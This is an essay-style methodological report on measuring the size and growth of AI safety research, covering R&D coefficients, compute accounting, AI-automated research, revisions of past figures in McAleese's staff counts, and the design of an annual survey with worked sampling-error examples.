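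*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that if 5% of a country's patents are for AI, so is 5% of its R&D spending. But across EU countries, AI's average share was 3.1% of patents and 14% of publications. A country with these shares and €10 billion of R&D would have €310 million of AI R&D based on patents, €1.4 billion based on publications, and €855 million based on the average of the two. Averaging the two measures doesn't show that either one follows spending.

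Several countries had no AI patents, so their coefficients are zero and the method gives them no AI investment in the categories that depend on patents. In one country, AI patents came to 133% of information technology patents, which is possible because the researchers identify the two groups separately. Taken literally, that coefficient would put AI's share of the country's computer spending above 100%.

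The estimate depends at least as much on the definition as on the coefficients. Fonteneau and colleagues include employees' skills, brands and the reorganisation of companies around AI, and R&D makes up only 13% of their total. The European Commission's research service had earlier estimated €12.7–16 billion for 2020.

One could estimate safety spending the same way, by multiplying AI R&D spending by safety's share of AI papers. Fonteneau and colleagues put American AI R&D spending at about €90 billion in 2023. The AI Safety Research Tracker found that 1.5% of that year's papers at three conferences were about safety, which would give €1.35 billion. ETO's share of about 2% would give €1.8 billion.

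Both results assume that a safety paper costs as much as any other AI paper. If safety papers cost only a fifth as much, the estimate falls from €1.35 billion to about €270 million. A lower cost is plausible, since few safety projects train a large model from scratch. Companies publish safety research more readily than capability research, which would also make the estimate too high.

The starting total may also be wrong. In 2015 the OECD noted that national accounts had so far left software research out of their R&D figures because they already counted it as software investment. Much AI research is software research, so the total multiplied by an R&D coefficient may exclude part of what it should measure.

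The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats AI as a separate kind of product for the first time, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029–2030 at the latest. These estimates will not separate safety from other AI work. Until a survey does, a safety coefficient can give only an order of magnitude, but survey results would make coefficients more useful. For example, if the computer science departments that reply spend 1.2% of their research money on safety, a statistician could apply that share to similar departments that did not reply, but not to a company such as OpenAI.

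### Chips in the accounts

At an AI company, computing power may cost more than the researchers who use it. In R&D accounts, renting chips is a current cost in the year of use, while buying them is a capital purchase. The company reports the full purchase in the year it pays and must leave out depreciation in later years to avoid counting the chips twice.

Suppose one lab buys $100 million of chips in 2026 and uses a fifth of them for safety research for four years. Another rents the same amount of computing power for $25 million a year and also uses a fifth for safety.

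| Lab | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys chips | $20m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rents chips | $5m | $5m | $5m | $5m |

The two labs do the same research, but one seems to stop spending on safety compute after a year. National accounts instead include the yearly cost of using up equipment in the value of R&D. *Frascati Manual R&D and the System of National Accounts* (Ker and Galindo-Rueda, 2017) compares the two frameworks. A safety survey could avoid the problem by also asking how many chip-hours each lab used.

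The safety share of a shared cluster is also hard to measure. The OECD suggests splitting the cost of shared equipment in proportion to the number of research staff who use it, time or floor space. These methods can give very different answers for chips. If safety researchers are 10% of a cluster's users but use 2% of its chip-hours, the safety share of a $100 million cluster is $10 million based on users and $2 million based on chip-hours. Chip-hours are the better basis, because a researcher who trains a large model uses far more of the cluster than one who reads its outputs.

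Free computing power may not appear in the accounts. The OECD excludes donated equipment and materials from R&D spending because no money changes hands, though it suggests that countries could record their market value separately. If a cloud company gives a university group $1 million of credits for safety experiments, the group's recorded spending may be the same as if it had run no experiments, but a count of chip-hours would include the computing power they used.

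### One pool of compute

Anthropic's 2026 securities filing, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic moves it between research, model development, serving customers and internal use. Safety is not one of these uses. An experiment on detecting deception could fall under research, and safety training under model development. Running a filter that checks customers' conversations could fall under serving customers, and is not R&D.

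In one day, a company may use the same chip to answer customers' questions for 14 hours, train a new model for six and run an interpretability experiment for four. The company pays one bill for all 24 hours. To find the safety share, someone would have to label each job when a researcher submits it, using the same rules for dual-purpose work as for staff time.

Gan also reports that, in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Safety research could be a large part of this, but the figure also includes training more capable models. The accounts are consistent with safety research receiving either 1% or 5% of compute spending. For a lab that spent $10 billion a year on compute, the difference would be $400 million, almost as much as Coefficient gave in 2025.

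Investors can judge whether a company can pay its bills without knowing what share of its money and computing power goes to safety, so financial filings are unlikely to include that share unless regulators ask for it. Without it, nobody could use a filing to check a promise like OpenAI's to give a fifth of its compute to alignment.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do some of the work that researchers used to do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. It covers all of the company's AI R&D, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

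FTEs leave this work out, because AI systems are not personnel. If *a* is the share of the work that AI systems do without people, a rough measure of the total is

total work in human equivalents = human FTEs ÷ (1 − *a*)

A team of 40 FTEs with an AI share of 26% would do as much work as about 54 people. At 50% it would do as much as 80, and at 90% as much as 400, but the FTE count would stay at 40 in all three cases.

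The formula shows how much FTEs could understate the work being done, but it shouldn't replace them. People may have helped with work that Claude "led", and the time they spend supervising Claude already counts toward FTEs. Some automated experiments are ones nobody would have paid a person to run. Small errors in the automated share also matter more as that share grows. If the true share is between 88% and 92%, the same 40 people could be doing the work of anywhere from 333 to 500.

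Spending figures measure automated research better than FTE counts do, but they are also incomplete. Suppose a lab replaces ten researchers who cost $5 million a year with $5 million of computing power for AI agents. It has ten fewer FTEs, but its R&D spending is the same because the cost has moved from labour to compute. If the agents then become ten times cheaper, spending falls by $4.5 million even though they do the same amount of research.

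Official statistics have the same difficulty in the rest of the economy. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue that official data poorly reflect how AI changes business processes and the organisation of work, and they recommend statistics based more on tasks and outcomes. For AI safety, a survey could ask what share of research tasks an AI system led, how many chip-hours it used, and how much time people spent checking its work. The survey would need to define "led", because one lab might use the word when a model wrote the code and another only when the model chose the experiment.

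### People, money and compute side by side

Combining researchers, dollars and chip-hours into a single number hides differences between organisations, whatever the conversion rate. The three measures should appear side by side, as they do for these three imaginary safety teams.

| Team | FTEs | R&D spending | Chip-hours | Share of tasks led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University theory group | 20 | $3m | 10,000 | 5% |
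| Nonprofit evaluation group | 20 | $8m | 500,000 | 15% |
| AI company team | 20 | $60m | 15,000,000 | 40% |

The three teams have the same number of FTEs, but the company has 85% of the money and 97% of the chip-hours. A report that measured only money or compute would almost leave out the other two teams. The company's researchers can also run experiments the university could not afford, which a count of people alone would not show.

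The spending column should show what performers spent on their own R&D that year, with grants and pledges in separate tables. Spending should include the cost of compute, so adding the value of the chip-hours would count that cost twice. Chip-hours need a conversion between older and newer chips, because a 2026 chip does far more calculation in an hour than a 2020 chip. The AI share should stay in its own column until labs agree on how to measure it.

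Existing figures show the value of such comparisons. McAleese's 1,100 FTEs include about 105 at the three largest AI companies and 75 at the UK AI Security Institute, leaving about 920 at other organisations. Dividing Manifund's $566 million for 2025 among them gives about $615,000 per FTE, which is a lot for a field with many nonprofits, doctoral students and fellows. Some of the money is probably counted twice, and some will pay for later years, courses or computing power. But some may also pay people missing from McAleese's list. If an FTE costs $300,000 and only two-thirds of the money paid for work in 2025, it would have supported about 1,260 FTEs, 340 more than the 920 on the list.

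## Measuring growth from one year to the next

McAleese's 2025 analysis implies two different growth rates for AI safety. The curve McAleese fitted to technical FTEs since 2010 rises by 21% a year, which doubles the field in about 3.6 years. But the headline totals grew from 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, which is 40% a year, or a doubling in about two years.

Both rates come from the usual formulas:

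annual growth = (last figure ÷ first figure)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

The 40% growth figure is wrong because the 2022 count of 400 and the 2025 count of 1,100 cover different things. In 2022 McAleese set out to count researchers, but the 2025 non-technical table includes nine rows labelled "advocacy", with 79 FTEs. The 2025 search also found more organisations. Coverage shrank in one respect, because the 2022 count included about 80 "other" people, such as independent researchers and academics, and the 2025 tables have no such group.

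If coverage is the share of the field that a count catches, then

measured growth = true growth × (coverage now ÷ coverage then)

The measured total grew by a factor of 2.75 in three years, while growth of 21% a year would give a factor of 1.77. The two figures would agree if the 2025 count covered a share of the field about 55% larger than the 2022 count did. A count that misses half the field every year still gives the right growth rate, but if coverage improves each year, the measured rate is too high.

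Most of the disagreement comes from policy work. Technical FTEs went from about 300 to 604, or 26% a year, which is close to the fitted curve. Non-technical FTEs went from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, but the starting figure is disputed. One reader of the 2022 post thought about 55 was more accurate, which would make the growth 109% a year.

### Giving organisations their present size in the past

McAleese plotted growth from 2010, but nobody had counted the workforce in some of those years. The 2025 analysis therefore uses each organisation's current size for every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

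The table uses two imaginary organisations to compare McAleese's assumption with the one from the 2022 post, in which each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. Organisation A, founded in 2015, has 40 staff in 2025, and B, founded in 2020, has 20.

| | Constant size | Steady growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2015 | 40 | 1 |
| Staff in 2020 | 60 | 21.5 |
| Staff in 2025 | 60 | 60 |
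| Annual growth, 2015–2025 | 4% | 51% |
| Annual growth, 2020–2025 | 0% | 23% |

Assuming constant sizes leaves out growth from hiring, because the measured field grows only when somebody founds an organisation. Assuming that organisations start with one person makes the growth rate depend heavily on that small first figure. If A began with five people, growth from 2015 to 2025 would be 28% a year instead of 51%.

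One of McAleese's readers, who remembered the field in 2015, would have guessed that it had at most 30 people then, but the new series has about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed this to the assumption that each organisation's size stayed constant. McAleese added that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation grew from one person, though not for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

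The constant sizes also seem to explain why the figure for 2016 rose from under 50 in the old post to over 100 in the new one. Another reader inferred a present undercount of 50 to 100% from that revision. But if we assume that each organization on the new list grew steadily from one person, the total for 2016 is about 34 technical FTEs, no higher than the old figure. The revision therefore isn't evidence of a present undercount, though the present count may well be far too low.

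The same rows also give three different growth rates for recent years.

| Source of the 2022 figure for technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, constant sizes | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| McAleese's count at the time | About 300 | 604 | 26% |
| 2025 list, steady growth from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |

Only the middle figure, 26%, is based on a count of organisations in 2022. It suggests that assuming constant sizes overestimates past staff numbers, while assuming growth from one person greatly underestimates them. The 2022 count missed some organisations, which biases the growth rate upward, but it also included the "other" group, which biases the rate downward. A rate of 20 to 30% a year seems plausible for technical staff at known organisations, and I wouldn't defend a narrower range.

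### A curve or a straight line

McAleese chose an exponential curve for technical FTEs because it fitted best. Yearly totals rebuilt from the rows of the list support that choice for 2010–2025 as a whole, where an exponential curve accounts for about 92% of the variation and a straight line for 78%. From 2020 onwards, a straight line fits better. It adds about 95 FTEs a year and accounts for 96% of the variation, compared with 80% for an exponential curve.

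Six data points are too few to show whether the workforce grows by a constant percentage or a constant number each year, but the choice has a large effect on forecasts. The 604 technical FTEs of 2025 would become about 1,570 in 2030 with growth of 21% a year, or about 1,080 with 95 added each year.

One reader thought the last points looked like the top of an S-curve, as if growth were ending. McAleese answered that the list dated from September 2025, so it omitted organisations founded later that year. The missing months explain only a little of the slowdown. Organisations founded in 2023 have 136 FTEs on the list, those founded in 2024 have 83, and those founded in the first nine months of 2025 have 24, which would come to 32 for the full year at the same pace.

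The constant sizes probably explain more of the flattening. The average organisation founded in 2023 had about 14 FTEs by 2025, after two years of hiring, but the series counts all of them in 2023. The average organisation founded in 2025 had about five. If the newest organisations grow as the older ones did, a later edition of the list will raise the figure for 2025, and the flattening will move to 2027 or 2028.

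McAleese found that a straight line fitted the number of non-technical FTEs well, but still described the growth as about 30% a year. When growth follows a straight line, the percentage rate falls as the field gets larger. A field that adds 40 people a year grows by 40% when it has 100 people and by 10% when it has 400. The 30% is also the annual rate needed to go from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025, and the 10 are Google DeepMind's present governance staff, counted as if they had worked there in 2010. If the 2010 figure were two, the rate would be 44%.

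### Correcting the past as well as the present

British statisticians had a problem much like McAleese's. The UK's survey of business R&D drew its sample from a list of companies already known to do research. The names came from other surveys, which covered every large company but only a random sample of small ones, so many small companies that did R&D never had a chance to be listed. In September 2022 the Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 from £26.9 billion to about £43.0 billion.

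Two months later ONS published a first figure for 2021, £46.9 billion. It had also recalculated the earlier years, and after further updates the 2020 figure was £44.0 billion, so growth was about 7%. Comparing the 2021 figure with the old 2020 figure of £26.9 billion would have given growth of 74%.

To recalculate the earlier years, the statisticians estimated how many companies the list had missed, by size and type of product, and corrected the level for 2018. They then applied the growth rates they had already published to the corrected level. This is called linking, and it needs one year for which both methods give a figure:

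linked figure for an earlier year = old figure for that year × (new figure ÷ old figure in the overlap year)

Suppose a better list of AI safety organisations gives 1,800 FTEs for 2026, while McAleese's method gives 1,300 for the same year. The new count is 1.38 times the old one, so the 2025 figure of 1,100 is scaled up to about 1,520. Growth is then 18%. Comparing 1,800 with the unadjusted 1,100 would have given 64%.

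Linking assumes that the number of people the old list missed grew at the same rate as the number it caught. In the example, the better list finds 500 extra FTEs in 2026. If there were only 200 extra in 2025, the true total grew from 1,300 to 1,800, or by 38%. The same doubt applies to the British correction, because small companies' claims for R&D tax relief had risen by 140% in five years while large companies' claims had not. Some of that rise may be due to companies learning about the relief, but ONS advised caution with its older growth rates. In AI safety, the growing share of papers by people outside the known organisations suggests that a linked series would understate growth.

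An OECD note on revisions (2022) recommends revising past figures as thoroughly as the data allow, so that trends stay consistent. It also acknowledges that users who see a large revision may conclude that the earlier statistics misled them, and trust the new ones less. The remedy is to publish the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change together.

The American green-jobs programme handled a change in its survey's scope well. Its first survey found 3,129,112 jobs in 2010. Before the second, a new edition of the industry classification merged some manufacturing industries outside the survey with others inside it, which widened the survey's scope even though the definition of "green" stayed the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics postponed the results by almost two months to study the effect. It then published the original and revised 2010 figures side by side in *Green Goods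 and Services (GGS) employment by industry sector*, where the revised total is 3,243,533.

There were 3,401,279 green jobs in 2011, so growth was 4.9% from the revised 2010 figure and would have been 8.7% from the original one. The gap was much wider in some parts of the total, such as the federal government, where growth was 2.2% from the revised figure and would have been 36% from the original.

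Some breaks in a data series take years to repair. In *Business enterprise research and development, UK* (2025), the Office for National Statistics says that detailed figures are comparable only from 2022, when a new sample design began, and that national totals are comparable from 2018. Three years after the big correction, the detailed back series was still unfinished. Stating which years readers can compare takes little effort, and McAleese's two posts would have benefited from such a statement.

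### Following the same organisations

A survey can also measure growth by asking the same organisations every year. According to its *Green Goods and Services Technical Note*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divided the 120,000 workplaces in its green-jobs survey into three panels and replaced one each year, so it could compare two-thirds of the sample directly with the year before.

The overlap between the two years' samples made the estimate of growth more precise. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty that comes from sampling, was about 34,000 jobs for the total. For the change between years it was 36,000, compared with about 48,000 if two equally precise samples had been entirely separate. The measured increase of 157,746 jobs therefore has a 90% margin of error of roughly 59,000 either way, which puts growth between 3.0% and 6.7%.

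The monthly American payroll figures rely on the same idea. The Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies last month's total by the change at workplaces that reported in both months, then adds an estimate for new and closed businesses. In a worked example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an industry had 50,000 employees in July. The workplaces that reported twice went from 25,000 to 26,000, and new businesses added a net 100 jobs:

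50,000 × (26,000 ÷ 25,000) + 100 = 52,100

In most months, jobs at new American businesses roughly offset those lost at businesses that close, so the final adjustment is small. It would be much larger in AI safety, where organisations founded since the start of 2023 have 243 of the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list, and the three that closed had 25. Following only the organisations that existed in 2022 would miss 40% of the technical staff.

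McAleese's two posts and the discussion of them give estimates for six of the same non-technical groups in both years.

| Organisation | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | 20 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
| Epoch AI | 4 | 20 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 10 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 3 |
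| Total | 30 | 93 |

The six groups' total grew by 46% a year. But the Leverhulme Centre's rise from 4 to 25 comes mostly from a change in whom McAleese counted there. If its 2025 figure is about six, as one of its researchers suggested, growth falls to 35% a year. Six groups are too few to represent the field, and five of the six estimates come from one person's judgement on two occasions. Following the same organisations removes the effect of a longer list, but not the effect of counting the same organisation by a different rule.

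### When a company reorganises

In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became VP of Research and Safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

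Suppose OpenAI had 200 people in safety teams and 800 in research before the change. Counting the staff of departments with "safety" in their name would give 200 in June. In August the same method could give 1,000, because the combined department has "safety" in its title, or zero, because no separate safety department remains. All 1,000 people may still be doing the same work.

Under the OECD's approach to R&D statistics, if an organisation moves to another category because it has changed, say through privatisation, the figures jump but have not been revised, whereas if the statistician changes the rule for assigning organisations to categories, the series has a break. A new reporting line would not affect a count of hours, which would fall only if Glaese's researchers spent less time on safety. That could happen gradually, as managers move people between projects, and a count of departments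 would not show it.

Olson's estimate of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI dates from four months before the merger. Anyone who repeats the estimate in 2027 will need to know which teams it included, but the published summary doesn't list them.

### How a series ends

The American green-jobs series produced only one growth rate because it ended after its second set of results, published on 19 March 2013. On 1 March, President Obama had ordered the across-the-board cuts that a budget law required, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had to save more than $30 million, or 5% of its budget, by the end of September. Its *BLS 2013 Sequestration Information* (2013) lists the green-jobs products first among those the bureau would eliminate to "protect core programs", ahead of its statistics on mass layoffs and its international comparisons.

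Quality was not the reason, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics had finished collecting the second year's data three months faster than the first, and the response rate had risen from 70.6% to 74.1%.

*Why conservatives should miss the BLS's Green Jobs data set*, a 2013 Washington Examiner article, mocked the survey for counting 160,000 jobs in school and employee busing as green. It still regretted the survey's loss, because a steady measure could hold Democrats to Obama's promise of five million green jobs. Only the first year's results were out when the article appeared, so there was no measure of growth yet. The large annual survey ended before it had run long enough to be useful.

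AI safety counts cost less to produce than R&D or green-jobs statistics, but they are also easier to abandon. McAleese's two posts are three years apart, and continuing the series depends on one person's willingness to repeat the count.

### Staff, papers and the rest of AI research

Growth looks much faster when measured by papers than by staff lists. The AI Safety Research Tracker found 48 safety papers at three large conferences in 2022 and 744 in 2025, an increase of 149% a year. If papers per person had stayed the same, the 300 technical FTEs of 2022 would have grown to about 4,650 by 2025.

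Part of the difference is that the conferences grew. They accepted 4,998 papers in 2022 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of 35% a year. Safety's share of accepted papers still rose more than sixfold. Newcomers from outside the known organisations wrote many of the additional safety papers, and most of these newcomers don't appear on staff lists. Some researchers may also have kept the same interests and begun to describe them as safety once language models were in wide use. The papers show that safety work has spread well beyond McAleese's list, but the number of people doing it probably hasn't grown fifteenfold.

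The last year of this series is also incomplete, because the 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS, one of the three conferences. Even so, the 999 safety papers counted for 2026 are already 34% more than in 2025.

It would help to know whether the safety workforce is growing faster than AI research as a whole, but there seems to be no consistent data on AI research staff over time. One of McAleese's readers argued that capability research was growing faster than safety, at perhaps 30 to 40% a year. The reader cited a doubling of machine-learning papers every two years and a rise in OpenAI's staff from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. That rise is 78% a year, but it includes employees who don't do research. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers were half of the staff in 2021 and a fifth in 2025. Their number would then have grown by 41% a year.

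The research share has probably fallen. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%. However, job postings indicate hiring plans, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

The reader is therefore comparing 21% annual growth in safety staff with a growth rate for AI research that comes partly from papers. Counting papers for both reverses the result, because safety papers grew by 149% a year and all accepted papers by 35%. Counting staff for both would require AI companies to publish, for at least two consecutive years, how many researchers they employ and how many of those work on safety.

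## A survey that could be repeated every year

At least one organisation already asks AI companies how many of their staff work on safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The institute asked each company to list the teams that focus primarily on technical safety research, and to say roughly how many full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers each team has.

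Five companies returned the questionnaire, and only one gave a number. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Some of that work may not be research. OpenAI listed research topics, Anthropic sent links to its teams' web pages, and Meta named its teams. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

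The set of respondents also keeps changing. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists replies from three of seven companies in July 2025: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). According to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), five of the eight companies covered in the December edition took part. xAI replied in July 2025 but not in July 2026, so anyone measuring growth between those editions would have to leave it out.

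Even if all nine companies had answered in full, the survey would have missed people, because the question covered only teams that focus primarily on safety. This excludes an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards in a product team. Companies were also supposed to count each person once, under their main team, which is a rule for headcounts, although the question was about FTEs.

### From definition to publication

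The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), a guide to measuring innovation, covers business surveys from their objectives and target population to the publication of results. For AI safety, the work could go in this order:

1. Write down the definition and keep it for several years.
2. Build the frame, the list of organisations to survey.
3. Sort the organisations into groups.
4. Test the questionnaire and send it.
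5. Correct for organisations that don't reply.
6. Estimate the total and its margin of error.
7. Publish the result, with revised figures for earlier years.

The definition would have nested tiers, so that people who disagree about the boundary of the field can use the same data. The survey frame could start from McAleese's list and add organisations that appear in conference papers, grant databases and fellowship records. The statistician should record every source in which each organisation appears, because the overlap between sources allows a capture–recapture estimate of how many organisations are missing.

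Industry codes would add little. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under code 7372, packaged software.

The OECD recommends surveying every business that is known or very likely to do R&D, and a sample of the rest. A few large organisations usually do so much of the R&D that leaving one out by chance would distort the estimate. An AI safety survey should therefore cover every large AI company and every dedicated safety organisation, including government institutes. University groups are more numerous and mostly small, so a random sample of the groups found through papers is enough.

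For groups that have never published on safety, the OECD suggests a different approach with two phases. A statistician first asks a large sample one yes-or-no question, then sends the full questionnaire to some of those who say yes. Suppose a country has 2,000 computer science groups that no source connects with safety. The statistician asks 500 of them whether they did any AI safety research last year, 50 say yes, and 25 of those get the full questionnaire. Each of the 25 then represents (2,000 / 500) × (50 / 25) = 8 groups. If the 25 average 1 FTE of safety research each, the estimate is 25 × 8 × 1 = 200 FTEs that a search of papers would have missed.

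An organisation's total number of staff is a poor guide to whether the survey should be certain to include it. A hospital with 6,000 employees may have three safety researchers, and a nonprofit with 30 employees may have 25. Once the survey has run for a year, the previous year's answers are a much better guide.

At a large company, probably no one person can answer every question. The head of a safety team knows what the work was for, the personnel department knows who was employed and when, and the finance department knows what the work cost. The OECD expects a questionnaire to pass between departments and recommends that a single contact person coordinate the reply. It also recommends testing the questions first. For this survey, two managers at the same company could fill in the form separately. If one reports 40 safety FTEs and the other 90, the instructions need revising.

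### Eight questions

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire has 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies, and just one covers the size of safety teams. A survey of the workforce could be much shorter:

1. On 31 December, how many people at your organisation were working on R&D of any kind? How many of them spent at least a tenth of their time on AI safety research?
2. Over the year, how many FTEs of R&D did your organisation do in total?
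3. How many of those FTEs went to research on (a) malfunctions or loss of control of advanced AI, (b) misuse of advanced AI, (c) discrimination and privacy, (d) the reliability of narrower systems, and (e) projects with safety and capability as equal aims? How many FTEs of support work, such as routine testing or advocacy, did you do in addition?
4. How much did you spend on your own safety R&D, divided into pay, rented computing power, other running costs, and purchases of equipment?
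5. How much of that money came from your own business income or investors, unrestricted donations, foundation grants, governments, AI companies and other sources?
6. How much did you pay other organisations to do safety R&D, and which organisations were they?
7. How many chip-hours did your safety R&D use, and on what type of chip? How many did all your R&D use?
8. What changed since last year, including mergers, reorganisations and the way you worked out these answers? What would last year's answer to question 3 have been if you had worked it out in the same way as this year's? How much do you plan to spend on safety R&D next year?

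The statistician can borrow official wording for the general R&D questions. *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual* (Galindo-Rueda and López-Bassols, 2022) proposes standard items for business R&D surveys as voluntary guidance. A company that already answers a national R&D survey could then copy its totals from that survey.

The statistician adds lines (a) and (b) of question 3 to get the core total, and all five lines to get the broad one, so respondents never have to decide whether their work is "core". Policy organisations would enter their research on the same lines and count briefings and campaigns as support. Their answers would replace McAleese's guesses about these organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

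The form should state that estimates are acceptable, because few organisations record hours by research topic. It should also include a worked example of an FTE calculation.

Question 6 is meant to prevent double counting. If a lab reports paying a university that doesn't report receiving the money, the statistician can call both. Question 8 identifies breaks in the series as they occur. A company that has merged two departments can report the merger and restate its old figure, so that nobody mistakes the change for growth.

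The last part of question 8 asks about planned spending but not planned staffing, because the OECD recommends collecting spending plans for the following year but has found that forecasts of personnel are unreliable. Actual spending may still differ considerably from the plans, so the results should show the two separately.

A nonprofit with four employees could probably finish the form in an hour or two. A large company would need much longer, mostly because question 3 requires it to go through its projects one by one. The statistician should offer large companies a call in advance and a form that matches how they keep their records. Twenty hours spent helping one company with 150 safety researchers will improve the accuracy of the total more than the same time spent on small nonprofits.

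### Organisations that don't reply

The simplest correction for non-response is to assume that organisations that didn't reply are like those that did. The OECD accepts this assumption only where there is reason to believe it. It may not hold here, because an organisation with little safety work may ignore a survey about safety, and one that is growing very fast may have no time to answer.

A statistician can check by telephoning a few of the missing organisations, chosen at random, and asking only question 3. If a missing organisation replied last year, its old answer is usually a better substitute than the average for similar organisations, because research effort varies so much between organisations. The published tables should show how much of each total comes from substitutes.

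Neither method works for a large AI company that has never replied. No other company is similar enough to OpenAI to stand in for it, and outside estimates of its safety staff range from 15 to 200. The statistician should publish one total for the organisations that answered and a second that adds a range for the missing company, because a precise figure based on a guess about OpenAI would be worse than leaving the company out.

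Response rates can hide such a gap. Suppose 90 of 95 organisations reply, but the other five are companies that do half of all the research. The response rate is 95% by number of organisations but 50% by amount of research. The OECD suggests weighting response rates by R&D spending for this reason.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. The survey covers every large AI company, 70 safety organisations and 200 university groups. The companies all reply and report 400 core FTEs between them. Fifty of the safety organisations reply, with a mean of 8 FTEs and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the replies vary) of 9. The statistician draws a random sample of 40 university groups, and all 40 reply, with a mean of 1.5 FTEs and a standard deviation of 2.

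For each group, the estimated total is the number of organisations, *N*, times the mean of those that replied:

- companies: 400
- safety organisations: 70 × 8 = 560
- university groups: 200 × 1.5 = 300

The sum is 1,260 FTEs. Its uncertainty comes from the 20 safety organisations and 160 university groups that supplied no data. If *n* organisations replied and *s* is their standard deviation, the standard error of a group's total is

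standard error = *N* × (*s* ÷ √*n*) × √(1 − *n* ÷ *N*)

The last factor shrinks as more of the group replies, and it reaches zero when everyone has. The companies therefore add no sampling error. For the others,

- safety organisations: 70 × (9 ÷ √50) × √(1 − 50 ÷ 70) = 47.6
- university groups: 200 × (2 ÷ √40) × √(1 − 40 ÷ 200) = 56.6

The two errors are independent, so they combine as squares:

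√(47.6² + 56.6²) = 73.9

The statistician multiplies this by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of about 145 FTEs. The estimate is therefore 1,260 FTEs, with a range of 1,115 to 1,405.

By the same formula, doubling the university sample to 80 groups would cut the margin to about 115, while getting replies from the last 20 safety organisations would cut it to about 111. Telephoning those 20 organisations would probably also cost less than sending questionnaires to 40 more university groups.

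Measuring growth is harder than measuring the total. If the next survey gives 1,400 with the same margin, the estimated increase will be 140, or 11%. If the two samples were completely separate, the margin on that increase would be 145 × √2, or about 205, so the field might not have grown at all. Keeping many of the same university groups in both samples would narrow that margin.

The margin of 145 covers only the luck of who was in the sample and who replied. It leaves out errors of definition and frame, and some of these could easily be larger:

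| What might be wrong | Corrected total |
|---|---|
| The 20 safety organisations that didn't reply average 5 FTEs, not 8 | 1,200 |
| The frame missed 100 university groups that average 1 FTE | 1,360 |
| The companies counted 200 FTEs of ordinary product work as core research | 1,060 |

The third error means that the true figure is below the published range, and a larger sample would not reveal the error. A reader who sees "plus or minus 145" may think it covers all the uncertainty, so whoever publishes the margin should state in the same sentence what it omits.

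### Who could run it

A national statistical office can require companies to answer, which is a great advantage. NCSES's *The Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey* describes an annual US survey of companies that perform or fund R&D. Companies that receive the form must complete it by law. The survey would reach OpenAI and Anthropic, but it covers only businesses with at least ten employees, which leaves out nonprofits, universities and very small firms. More than half of the active technical organisations on McAleese's list have five FTEs or fewer.

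The Annual Business Survey, another official American survey, may have room for a few questions on AI safety. It covers R&D, innovation and emerging technologies, and the agencies can rotate topics on and off, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey FAQ*. Because the agencies could later drop the safety questions, the survey would suit a trial better than a permanent series.

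Each statistical office can compel answers only within its own country. The American agencies can't require DeepSeek to respond, and if a company's safety researchers are split between San Francisco and London, the agencies would count only those in San Francisco. A worldwide total would need several countries' offices to ask the same questions, as they do for R&D, and the OECD took decades to arrange that.

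An AI safety institute would understand the answers better than a statistical office would. The staff of the UK AI Security Institute can tell a new evaluation method from a routine test, and they already work with the large companies. But the institute isn't a regulator and can't force anyone to respond. It also depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models, which might make it reluctant to challenge a doubtful figure. And because it is one of the largest organisations on the list, it would be counting its own staff.

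A university can't compel replies either, though other academics may be more willing to answer it. GovAI's *New Survey* asked 92 leading experts in AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices, and 51 (55%) replied. At that rate, a statistician who wants 40 replies from university groups would have to write to about 73. The number may be higher, because adding up a department's hours takes more work than giving an opinion.

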